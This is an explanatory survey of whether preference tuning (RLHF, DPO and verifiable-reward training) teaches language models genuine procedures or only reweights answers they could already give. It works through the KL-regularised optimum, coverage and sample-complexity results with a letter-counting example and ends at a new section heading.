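# Whether preference tuning teaches language models procedures or only reshapes what they are likely to say

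## How preference tuning works and what counts as a procedure

Preference tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People, or AI models standing in for them, judge which of several answers to a request is best, and developers then adjust the model so that it produces more answers like the preferred ones. This clearly affects the model's tone, format and readiness to follow instructions, but its effect on skill is harder to establish.

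Suppose people ask a chatbot how many times the letter e occurs in "bookkeeper" and reward it whenever it answers 3. After thousands of such questions about different words, it will probably be right more often. It may have learned to count letters, or it may have learned which numbers tend to be right for which sorts of word. Either would raise its score, so researchers can tell which it learned only by testing it on questions unlike those in its training.

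### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. "Bookkeeper" might reach the network as two code numbers, one for "book" and one for "keeper", rather than as ten letters. The model can learn spellings from its training text, but it has to recall the letters of a word that a person could just read. Letter counting, including the well-known problem of counting the r's in "strawberry", is a good test case partly because this makes a task that is trivial for a child awkward for the network.

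In each run, called a forward pass, the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the whole answer as produced this way, one token at a time. If the network gives "3" a probability of 0.4 after the question about "bookkeeper", the chatbot will answer 3 in about four tries out of ten. All the training methods below change such probabilities by changing the network's internal weights.

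A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so a model has the same number of successive computing steps for each token, however much it has to count. If it answers immediately, it must do all its counting within those steps. A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps before the final answer, which is called chain of thought. For "bookkeeper", it might write each letter on its own line with a running total beside it. Each line becomes input for later forward passes, so the model can read the total from the text.

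### The stages of training

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text, usually on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A tuned model built on Llama also names Bush, but it gives one complete sentence with his dates in office. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a base model may even respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

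Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on example answers, and each update raises the probability of each token in the example, given the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which set the pattern for many later chatbots. The project hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The examples can add something the model did not have. If they spell out words letter by letter with a running total, the model gets direct practice in every step of counting, which teaches it much more than being told whether its final answer is right.

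Preference tuning starts from the fine-tuned model. Its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also needs a second model to predict human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used such pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Only differences between scores matter. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and equal scores correspond to an even chance. The judgements behind the scores are noisy, as the labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

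In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model samples answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers relative to the rest. Hanada shows that the basic update is nearly the same as in supervised fine-tuning, except that the examples are the model's own answers, each weighted by its reward. So the method can directly strengthen only what the model samples. If none of the sampled answers spells the word out, training never rewards spelling it out. The indirect effects are less clear, because all answers depend on the same network weights, so a change that favours one answer also alters others.

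A language model trained for too long against a reward model can end up producing nonsense that scores well, because the reward model assigns a score to any string of tokens. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty compares the probabilities that the tuned model gives to its own answers with those given by the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a single setting, β, that controls how strongly the penalty applies. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small one lets it change more to increase the reward. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is a reweighted version of the reference model's own distribution of answers, and much of the suspicion that preference tuning cannot teach anything new comes from this result.

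For counting, the form of the reward matters as much as the penalty. The reward model scores the whole answer, not the separate steps, so a lucky guess of 3 can score as high as a careful count. The score also does not depend directly on whether the answer is correct. Hanada warns that people may rate a wrong answer highly because it looks convincing, and a labeller who does not count the letters could make that mistake.

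Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same trade-off between reward and penalty as RLHF, but with a simpler method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round count for more. Rafailov and colleagues described the developer's goal as selecting the desired behaviour from the wide range of things a model knows and can do. DPO also differs from RLHF in that its pairs may come from an existing dataset. The preferred answers may therefore be ones that the model in training would hardly ever write, which bears on whether DPO can teach.

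A third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), resembles RLHF but uses a program to check answers instead of using preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, describes a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On mathematics problems, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, including some instructions with a checkable condition, and training kept the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Letter counting suits RLVR well because one line of code can check any count. The reward then measures correctness exactly, whereas a human judgement only approximates it, but it still does not depend on how the model reached its number.

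In the opening example, "rewarding correct counts" could mean either asking people which reply they prefer or running a program to check the count, and the two may well teach different things.

Current models usually go through several of these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model that goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order, and a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a version with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then about 200,000 preference pairs, then about 105,000 prompts with automatic checks and no penalty for drift. A skill in the finished model could have come from any of these stages or from the base model. Researchers can trace its source in Olmo 3 by testing the model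 after each stage, but they mostly cannot do this for the leading commercial models because, as Lambert notes, the companies have not released full details of their training.

### What counts as a procedure

A procedure is a sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, regardless of the input's wording or length or how plausible the answer seems. For example, a person can count the e's in a word by starting a total at zero, going through the letters in order, adding one at each e and reporting the total. Column addition with carrying is also a procedure. A language model could carry out such steps inside the network during a forward pass or in writing as a chain of thought, and either would count as using a procedure. If a chatbot writes a short program and a computer runs it, the count will also be right, but the program does the counting after the model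 decides to use it and writes it.

"Every input" is an ideal that people working with pencil and paper don't meet either. In practice, the answer depends on four kinds of evidence.

The most obvious way to test whether a model has learned a procedure for counting letters is to vary the length of the input. If the training used words of up to ten letters, researchers can try strings of thirty. A model could in principle memorise the answers for common words, but it could not do so for all strings of even twenty letters, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ of them. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes do not cancel out, will get about 90 per cent of ten-step counts right and 74 per cent of thirty-step counts. A gradual decline like this fits a procedure with occasional slips. A collapse in accuracy just past the longest training example suggests that the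 model learned something tied to that length, although long inputs can also cause errors for other reasons, such as the model losing track of positions in the text.

A model that has learned a procedure should also be able to apply it when the symbols or wording change. Counting the # signs in a row of # and @ takes the same steps as counting the e's in a word, and "how often does e occur in this word" has the same answer as "count the e's". A model that has learned the procedure may still fail on new symbols because they are tokenized differently, so it helps to check first that it can copy out the string one symbol at a time.

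The pattern of errors can also help show whether a model is counting. Adding an e to "bookkeeper" to make "bookkeeeper" raises the number of e's from 3 to 4, but 3 remains the familiar answer. Someone who counts the letters would find the misspelling no harder than the correct word. A model that keeps answering 3 is probably giving the plausible answer, though it might instead be correcting the spelling and then counting accurately. Random strings avoid this problem because they have no familiar spelling. Researchers can then check whether wrong answers cluster around numbers that are common in text or scatter around the true count.

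The remaining test is whether a sequence of steps, written or internal, produces the answer. A model can write out a count without using it to get the final number. To check, a researcher can change the running total halfway through, say from 2 to 5, and let the model continue. If the final answer goes up by three, the model was using the total. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the written count, or it may have recovered from the error by counting again. The lines that follow usually show which. For steps inside the network, researchers change the internal values that seem to carry the count and observe the effect on the output. This is much harder, but it gives the most direct evidence that the model is using a procedure.

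### Taught, elicited or merely shifted

When a model counts better after tuning, the training may have taught it a new procedure. It may instead have brought out a procedure the model already had but seldom used, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may have shifted the answers towards numbers that are more often right, with no procedure involved.

The last of these can raise a score a good deal. If half of the correct answers in a set of questions are 1 and the rest are spread over 2 to 5, a model that picks evenly among the five numbers scores 20 per cent. If training pushes it to answer 1 every time, it scores 50 per cent without learning anything about letters. It could do better with finer rules of thumb, such as giving larger numbers for longer words. But it would still give wrong answers for "bookkeeeper" and long random strings, and it would keep no running total that a researcher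 could alter.

Examining the model before tuning helps distinguish eliciting a procedure from teaching one. Suppose the untuned model usually gave a number immediately, but in three samples out of a hundred it spelled the word, kept a total and got the count right, and it could do the same with strings of thirty letters. After tuning, it works this way in 95 samples out of a hundred. The gain is large and useful, but the model could already carry out every step. A user might have had the same benefit by adding "spell the word out first" to the question. If tuning had taught the procedure, no such samples would have appeared before it. The old model would have lost the total after a few letters however the user phrased the request, and the tuned model would keep it, even on strings longer than any in its training.

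A taught procedure and an elicited one can both pass all four tests, so they may be impossible to tell apart after training. The difference lies in what the model could do before training, and Li and Liu (2026) base their account on this in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. Almost any answer is strictly possible before tuning, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of tokens. Li and Liu therefore ask whether the model could produce the behaviour in practice, within a limited budget of samples and search. They call the set of such behaviours the model's "accessible support". Training that makes behaviours in this set more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They argue that a better score does not by itself show that the set has grown. They also admit that the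 set has no unique measure, and that its contents depend on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the budget. Whether a procedure counts as taught therefore depends on how hard someone looked for it in the earlier model.

Their division is too coarse for counting because it groups the elicited procedure with the shifted answers, since in both cases training has reweighted what the model could already produce. A user who needs the count for an unfamiliar string can depend on the elicited procedure but will find the shifted answers useless.

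Searching the earlier model for an ability to count letters can also mislead, because there are so few plausible answers. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that guesses evenly among five numbers, one of them right, will hit the right one at least once in 16 samples about 97 per cent of the time, so a high pass@k is not evidence that the model can count. To show elicitation, researchers have to find the working steps in the earlier model's samples, or a prompt that makes it count reliably.

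Researchers also have to choose the right earlier model for comparison. If supervised fine-tuning on another model's worked examples taught the model a procedure and preference tuning then made it habitual, comparing the finished chatbot with the base model would show only that the two stages together taught the procedure. Researchers would need to compare the chatbot with the fine-tuned model to see that preference tuning had only elicited it.

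## What the training objective implies in theory

RLHF and DPO both aim for the best trade-off between reward and penalty, which an exact formula gives for any single prompt. Much of the recent theory deals with how real training falls short of this ideal.

### The best trade-off for a single prompt

Take one prompt and let y stand for a complete answer, including any steps the model writes out. Call the reference model's probability for that answer q(y), the tuned model's probability p(y) and the reward r(y). The aim of training is to find the probabilities p(y) that maximise

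average reward − β × KL(p, q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of p(y)/q(y) for each answer and average over the answers that the tuned model gives:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)).

Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the tuned model always gives an answer that the reference model gave a quarter of the time, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reference model gave that answer only one time in twenty, the divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. Adopting a rarer answer therefore produces a larger divergence, which becomes infinite if the reference model never gives that answer. The setting β converts divergence into reward points. At β = 0.5, moving one unit away from the reference model improves the objective only if it raises the average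 reward by more than half a point.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best p(y) with standard calculus. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. On answer y it is worth r(y) − β × (log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1), which is the reward minus the rise in the penalty. Setting this equal to one constant for all answers and solving for p(y) gives

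p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z, the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan also shows that this optimum is unique. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, so it covers RLVR with a penalty as well as RLHF.

Tuning multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. An answer with a reference probability of zero therefore stays at zero. Two answers with the same reward also keep the same ratio of probabilities as before tuning, whatever the value of β.

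### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how many r's there are in "strawberry", and the reference model answers in one of three ways. It says "2" directly with probability 0.70, says "3" directly with probability 0.25, or spells the word out and reaches 3 with probability 0.05. Let β be 0.5 and let every correct answer earn a reward of 1. The factor for a correct answer is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and the factor for a wrong answer is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives weights of 0.70, 1.85 and 0.37, which sum to 2.92. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the third column of the table.

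| Answer | Before tuning | Reward 1 for any correct answer | Reward 1.5 for the spelled-out count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" directly | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| "3" directly | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Spells the word out, reaches 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Accuracy rises from 30 to 76 per cent, mostly because the model guesses "3" more often. Guessing directly is still five times as common as counting, because both earn the same reward. On a test, the rise would look like a large gain in skill.

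The penalty keeps the optimum from favouring counting more strongly. The tuned model in the third column has a divergence of 0.45, so it scores 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.54. A model that always spelled the word out would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be 1.50 because that answer was rare before tuning. Its total of −0.50 would be lower than the untuned reference model's score of 0.30.

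Raters who can see the working may prefer it. If they give the spelled-out count a reward of 1.5 and the bare "3" still gets 1, the probability of the count rises to 0.28 and that of the guess falls to 0.52. The count would need a reward of about 1.80 to become as common as the guess. If raters reward the working, their preferences can therefore favour a procedure over a lucky guess, which a check of the final number cannot do.

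A weaker penalty magnifies the effect of differences in reward. At β = 0.1, the wrong answer nearly disappears in both versions of the example. With equal rewards, the guess has a probability of 0.83 and the count 0.17, so the ratio is still five to one. With the higher reward for working, the count reaches 0.97.

Developers use a wide range of β values. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. At 0.3, a lead of one reward point multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 28. At 0.001, the multiplier has more than 400 digits, so the penalty hardly restrains the optimum. The best value depended on the task. With β at 0.3, the model kept a wide variety of answers on the PantryPlan task, and at least one of eight samples was correct for 83 per cent of problems. On another task, MathIR, the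 same setting gave only 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a method that used no penalty but retrained the model on correct solutions it had found earlier.

### Tuning as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r(y)/β) serves as the evidence, and the best tuned model is the posterior.

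On this reading, the penalty preserves the fluency and variety of the original model as well as guarding against faulty reward models. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

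The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Training is one method, and filtering the reference model's samples is another. In the strawberry example with equal rewards, a program could keep every answer of 3 and randomly discard about 86 per cent of the answers of 2. The remaining answers would be 76 per cent correct, with guesses and counts in the same five-to-one ratio, so a user could not tell them from the output of the perfectly tuned model. The program would need about two and a half samples for each answer it kept, but it would not change any weights. For a single prompt, then, sampling and filtering the reference model could produce anything that the ideally tuned model would.

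Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. The posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. Their account also does not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence.

### Why DPO has the same target

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the same formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × log(p(y)/q(y)) + β × log Z. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But predicting a rater's choice requires only the difference between two rewards, and the Z term cancels because it is the same in both. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the raters' choices.

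In the strawberry example, rewards of 1.5 and 1 mean that raters choose the spelled-out count over the bare "3" about 62 per cent of the time. Given enough comparisons among all three answers, ideal DPO training with β at 0.5 would produce the values in the last column of the table. The bare "3" would still be nearly twice as common as the spelled-out count, so DPO's objective partly explains why it often fails to reverse such rankings in practice.

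### What the formula leaves open

The formula treats each prompt separately. If the training data include "strawberry" but not "carrot", it specifies the optimal answer probabilities for "strawberry" but not for "carrot". A real network uses the same weights to answer both. Training that makes the model spell out "strawberry" may lead it to spell out every word, including words the reference model almost never spelled out. But the training could also make "3" a more likely answer for every word, and the model would then get "carrot" wrong more often. Both outcomes are compatible with an optimal result on "strawberry". A procedure has to work for every input, so the formula alone is not enough to determine whether training has taught one.

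The rule that zero stays at zero rarely applies in practice, because softmax, the function that produces a language model's probabilities, almost never gives an exact zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option a probability above zero, the optimum does too. The practical limit is on how far a small probability can rise. With rewards between 0 and 1, tuning to the optimum can multiply a probability by at most exp(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. With a weak penalty (a small β), an extremely rare answer could therefore become common if it were the only one to earn the reward.

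Training would have to find that answer first, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. Fan says the optimum is a target that practical algorithms may not reach.

### How training can stall

Some developers drop the penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did in its RLVR stage. If all correct answers earn the same reward, every mixture of them is then equally good under the objective, and how often the model guesses rather than counts depends on the course of training.

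That course tends to favour answers that are already common. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable score. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the strawberry example with a reward of 1.5 for counting, the average reward before tuning is 0.325. The first update raises the score of the guess by 0.25 × 0.675, or 0.169, and the score of the count by 0.05 × 1.175, or 0.059, each multiplied by the same step size. The guess's score rises more even though counting has the higher reward. The penalty does not affect this first step, because the model has not yet moved away from the reference.

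In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with a single prompt, for which the base model gives a best answer at least once in six samples on average. They prove that REINFORCE then drives the probability of the best answer close to zero, while the average reward keeps rising. An answer that rare contributes almost nothing to further updates, so training stalls. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the developer demands a result closer to the optimum. They call this failure coverage collapse.

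The setup rules out several obvious explanations for the collapse. The problem has only one prompt and no shared weights, and each update is calculated exactly rather than estimated from samples. A penalty tied to the base model does not prevent the collapse either, because any penalty weak enough to permit a large improvement also permits the collapse. The theorem shows that such failures can occur but does not establish how often they do.

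Something similar may happen in practice. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which questions models could answer correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Across its benchmarks, models lost correct answers to more questions than they gained, but they often became more reliable on the questions they could still answer.

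Huang and colleagues propose updating the reference model regularly, so that the penalty applies to the distance from a recent version. Each round can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If every round reached its own optimum, the tilts would multiply, giving each answer a factor of exp(t × r(y)/β) after t rounds. In the strawberry example with the higher reward for working, counting would overtake guessing in the second round and be about thirty times as common after five. With equal rewards, the ratio would stay at five to one however many rounds were run. Resetting the reference therefore lets a model move far from where it started, but changes the ratio between two answers only if their rewards differ.

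### Coverage

These results all depend on coverage, which is how often the model gives good answers to begin with. Huang and colleagues measure it by the average number of samples needed to get one of the best answers. If only the spelled-out count of "strawberry" qualifies as best, the number is 20. If every correct answer qualifies, it is 3.3, because correct direct guesses are included. A model can therefore have good coverage of rewarded answers even if it rarely uses the procedure that a developer hopes to teach.

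In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a more detailed measure. They ask how often an ideal source of good answers gives an answer that is at least N times less likely under the model. If this happens rarely, about N samples from the model will usually include a good answer. They prove that low values of this measure are both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where best-of-N means drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

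If a model finds the right answer once in a million attempts and training samples 64 answers per prompt, a success will turn up about once in 16,000 prompts. When all the answers to a prompt earn zero, the model learns nothing from them under the basic algorithm. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models without initial coverage failed to learn when only complete success earned a reward, though rewards for partial progress can change this result.

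Chen and colleagues also explain how base models acquire coverage. Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text it is trying to predict. Small prediction errors add up over the tokens of an answer, so the total can look bad for long answers. Coverage depends only on how often the mismatch between the model and the data exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that training on next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, without the same dependence on length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the match to the training data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. When they allowed many samples per problem, coverage was the better predictor of success.

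The proofs assume that the model can represent the source of its training text exactly, and that this text contains good answers reasonably often. If people rarely write out letter counts, the principle gives no reason to expect a base model to produce them.

Researchers also cannot measure coverage directly, because they do not know the ideal distribution, so they often use pass@k instead. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as one working measure of whether a model can reach complete solutions, but does not equate the two.

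### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many reward queries reinforcement learning needs when coverage is poor. Each reward query checks whether one answer submitted during training is right.

The setting is much simpler than that of a real language model. The network's internal features stay fixed, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each token. The reward is 1 for that exact sequence and 0 for anything else. Another assumption is that some choice of weights for the final layer would rank every correct next token above the alternatives by a clear margin.

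If the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability α, a form of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE, can make that response almost certain. The number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so this is practical for a response that the base model gives one time in a hundred.

The barrier concerns the prompts on which the base model does worst. Suppose a developer wants an error rate below 5 per cent. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile as the highest probability that the base model gives to the correct response on any of the worst 5 per cent of prompts. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to one divided by this quantile. If the base model does no better than chance on those prompts, the quantile is 1/k^N, and the number of queries grows exponentially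 with the length of the response. The bound applies to every algorithm that learns from the base model and whole-answer rewards, so improving policy gradient would not remove it.

Suppose counting the r's in a thirty-letter string required thirty decisions, each between adding one and leaving the total alone. A model that guessed every time would get the whole sequence right about once in a billion attempts. If a checker marked each decision as the model made it, the model could try both options at each step, which would take at most 60 checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a general version of this result. For N decisions with k options each, accurate step rewards make the worst-case number of checks grow in proportion to N × k instead of k to the power N. Step rewards can therefore take a model well beyond what its base could do, but the checker must recognise every correct step.

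More pre-training does not easily solve this problem. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in the worst case, lifting the likelihood quantile above chance takes about as many labelled examples as bringing the base model's own error rate down to the target. By that point, whole-answer rewards have little left to add.

They also ran a small experiment with 128-token responses and 32 options for each token. For 4 of the 32 groups of prompts, the base model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion. After 4,000 training steps with whole-answer rewards, none of these four groups improved, while step rewards raised their average. They then compared the base and finished versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 samples per problem. The finished model was more reliable overall, but both versions scored zero on the hardest problems. That fits the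 theory, though a model with a 2 or 3 per cent chance of solving a problem could easily fail 64 times in a row.

The theorem leaves open whether RLVR can teach counting, because its lower bounds hold for some combination of features, prompts and base model, not for all of them. In a real network, training also changes the internal features, and practice on short words might raise the chance of success on long ones before the model trains on them. The theorem also assumes a single correct response, which does not fit letter counting well. When a program checks only the final number, rewarded answers are easy to find, and the difficulty is that many of them are guesses.

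### Why a reward model can help

RLHF often gives better results than DPO, which is puzzling if they have the same target. The reward model learns only from the human comparisons that DPO also uses, and sampling more answers from the language model adds no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches reach the same result under ideal conditions, mainly that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions.

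They then tested the approaches on summarising posts with Pythia language models, using the DPO algorithm for both to make the comparison fair. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the language model, and used the best and worst as a training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that its advantage comes simply from having more training examples.

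Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, which they call the generation-verification gap. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A fairly small amount of data may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging summaries. Reinforcement learning can then search for a model that does well by that rule and ignore models that would be optimal only under a more complicated one. DPO has to learn to produce good summaries directly from the comparisons, so it has more possible models to choose among.

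If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited the summaries to two words, which makes writing them much simpler, and online training then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. They also replaced the usual preferences with a score for how many words a summary shared, in order, with one written by a person. A reward model would in effect have to contain the human summary to judge by that score, so producing a good summary would be no harder than judging one. Online training brought no improvement in that test. Reward models much smaller than the language model also picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

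The explanation is still disputed. DPO's changes to the model's probabilities also define an implicit reward model, which tends to do worse on unfamiliar data than a separate one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, present evidence against the idea that this happens because generating answers is harder than verifying them. Their evidence concerns why DPO's implicit reward models generalise poorly, and it does not refute Swamy and colleagues' results on short summaries.

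For letter counting, the size of the gap probably depends on the form of the answer. To judge whether a bare "3" is right, a reward model has to recall or compute the number of r's itself, which is as hard as answering the question. If the answer spells out the word with a running total, the reward model can check one line at a time, and each check is much simpler than the whole count. Swamy and colleagues' account would then predict a larger advantage for RLHF over DPO when the model shows its working than when it gives only a number.

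## Arguments over whether a procedure differs from a reshaped distribution

In the formula for the best trade-off, tuning reweights the reference model's answers, and researchers disagree about how much this rules out. Some conclude that tuning can only choose among abilities the model already has. Others reply that learning a procedure is also a reweighting, though a large one.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

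The best-known version of the first view dates from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 training examples. They concluded that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment, their word for the later tuning, teaches it which formats to use with people. This claim became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a tuned model counts letters well, the hypothesis implies that it learned to count during pretraining and that tuning only led it to answer in a format that uses the skill.

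Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the original hypothesis left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined, so supporters and critics argued about different claims. Supporters pointed to how few examples tuning needs, how few weights it must change, or how much a good prompt can do without changing any. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance would level off after a little tuning, and found that it often does not. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on tasks such as mathematics. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted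 as superficial only what a base model could gain from changes to its output layer, the last step before the token probabilities. These changes made the model safer and less toxic, but it still fell short of the tuned model on school mathematics and factual questions.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. They define a task as a range of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a given score is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. A program with access to a language model can be much shorter, because it only has to contain the instructions, examples or weight changes that the model lacks. The hypothesis then becomes that many useful tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set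 no threshold for "short" and instead plot the best score against program length.

No method can compute the shortest program in general, so they built programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some of the programs contain a prompt. Others contain training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them before it answers, and others contain the finished weight changes. The model compresses any text in the program. A token it gives a probability of one half takes up one bit, and a token it gives a probability of one in a thousand takes up about ten. Python libraries don't count toward the length.

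On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. The script for one prompting method takes up 3,704 bits, so if the program used that method, the prompt took up only about 650 bits. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. The researchers also use this to answer critics who found slow, continued improvement, arguing that the last few points of accuracy may need far more information than the first fifty.

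Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from different stages of training. With random weights, no program raised its GSM8K score above 1.1 per cent. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6 per cent, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. These results suggest that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. Post-training combined several methods, so the result does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. The post-training data also included the GSM8K training problems, which the researchers say could explain part of the reduction in program length.

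The restated hypothesis concerns tasks that are hard to program without a model, so it has little bearing on letter counting, which takes one line of Python. The shortest program for that task might count the letters itself and ignore the model. Even for mathematics problems in words, 650 bits could be enough to encode an instruction to work step by step, which is an instruction to use a procedure. A short program shows that the model needed little new information, but not whether it already had a procedure or just a good estimate of which answers are plausible.

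Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a measure in bits to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching one. For each training example, they count the bits the model needed to encode the answer on its first pass, subtract the average the finished model needs for answers to new questions, and add up the differences. If the model averages 0.8 bits per answer on its first pass through 1,000 examples, and the finished model averages 0.5 bits on new ones, the total is 300 bits. Training on random answers gives a total near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new questions.

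Elicitation should take few bits, because one example can be enough to show a model which of its skills to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that the right reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may settle which. In experiments that train only a small set of added weights, they report that performance suffers once the total number of bits exceeds roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per added weight when tuning elicits a skill, while the threshold for teaching one is above 1. Teaching a model a component skill such as multiplication beforehand lowered the threshold for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. But the total reflects any improvement in prediction, including improvement from a shortcut, so a large total could mean that a model had learned to count or that it had learned many rules of thumb about words. The analysis also covers only supervised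 fine-tuning.

### A predictor under a condition

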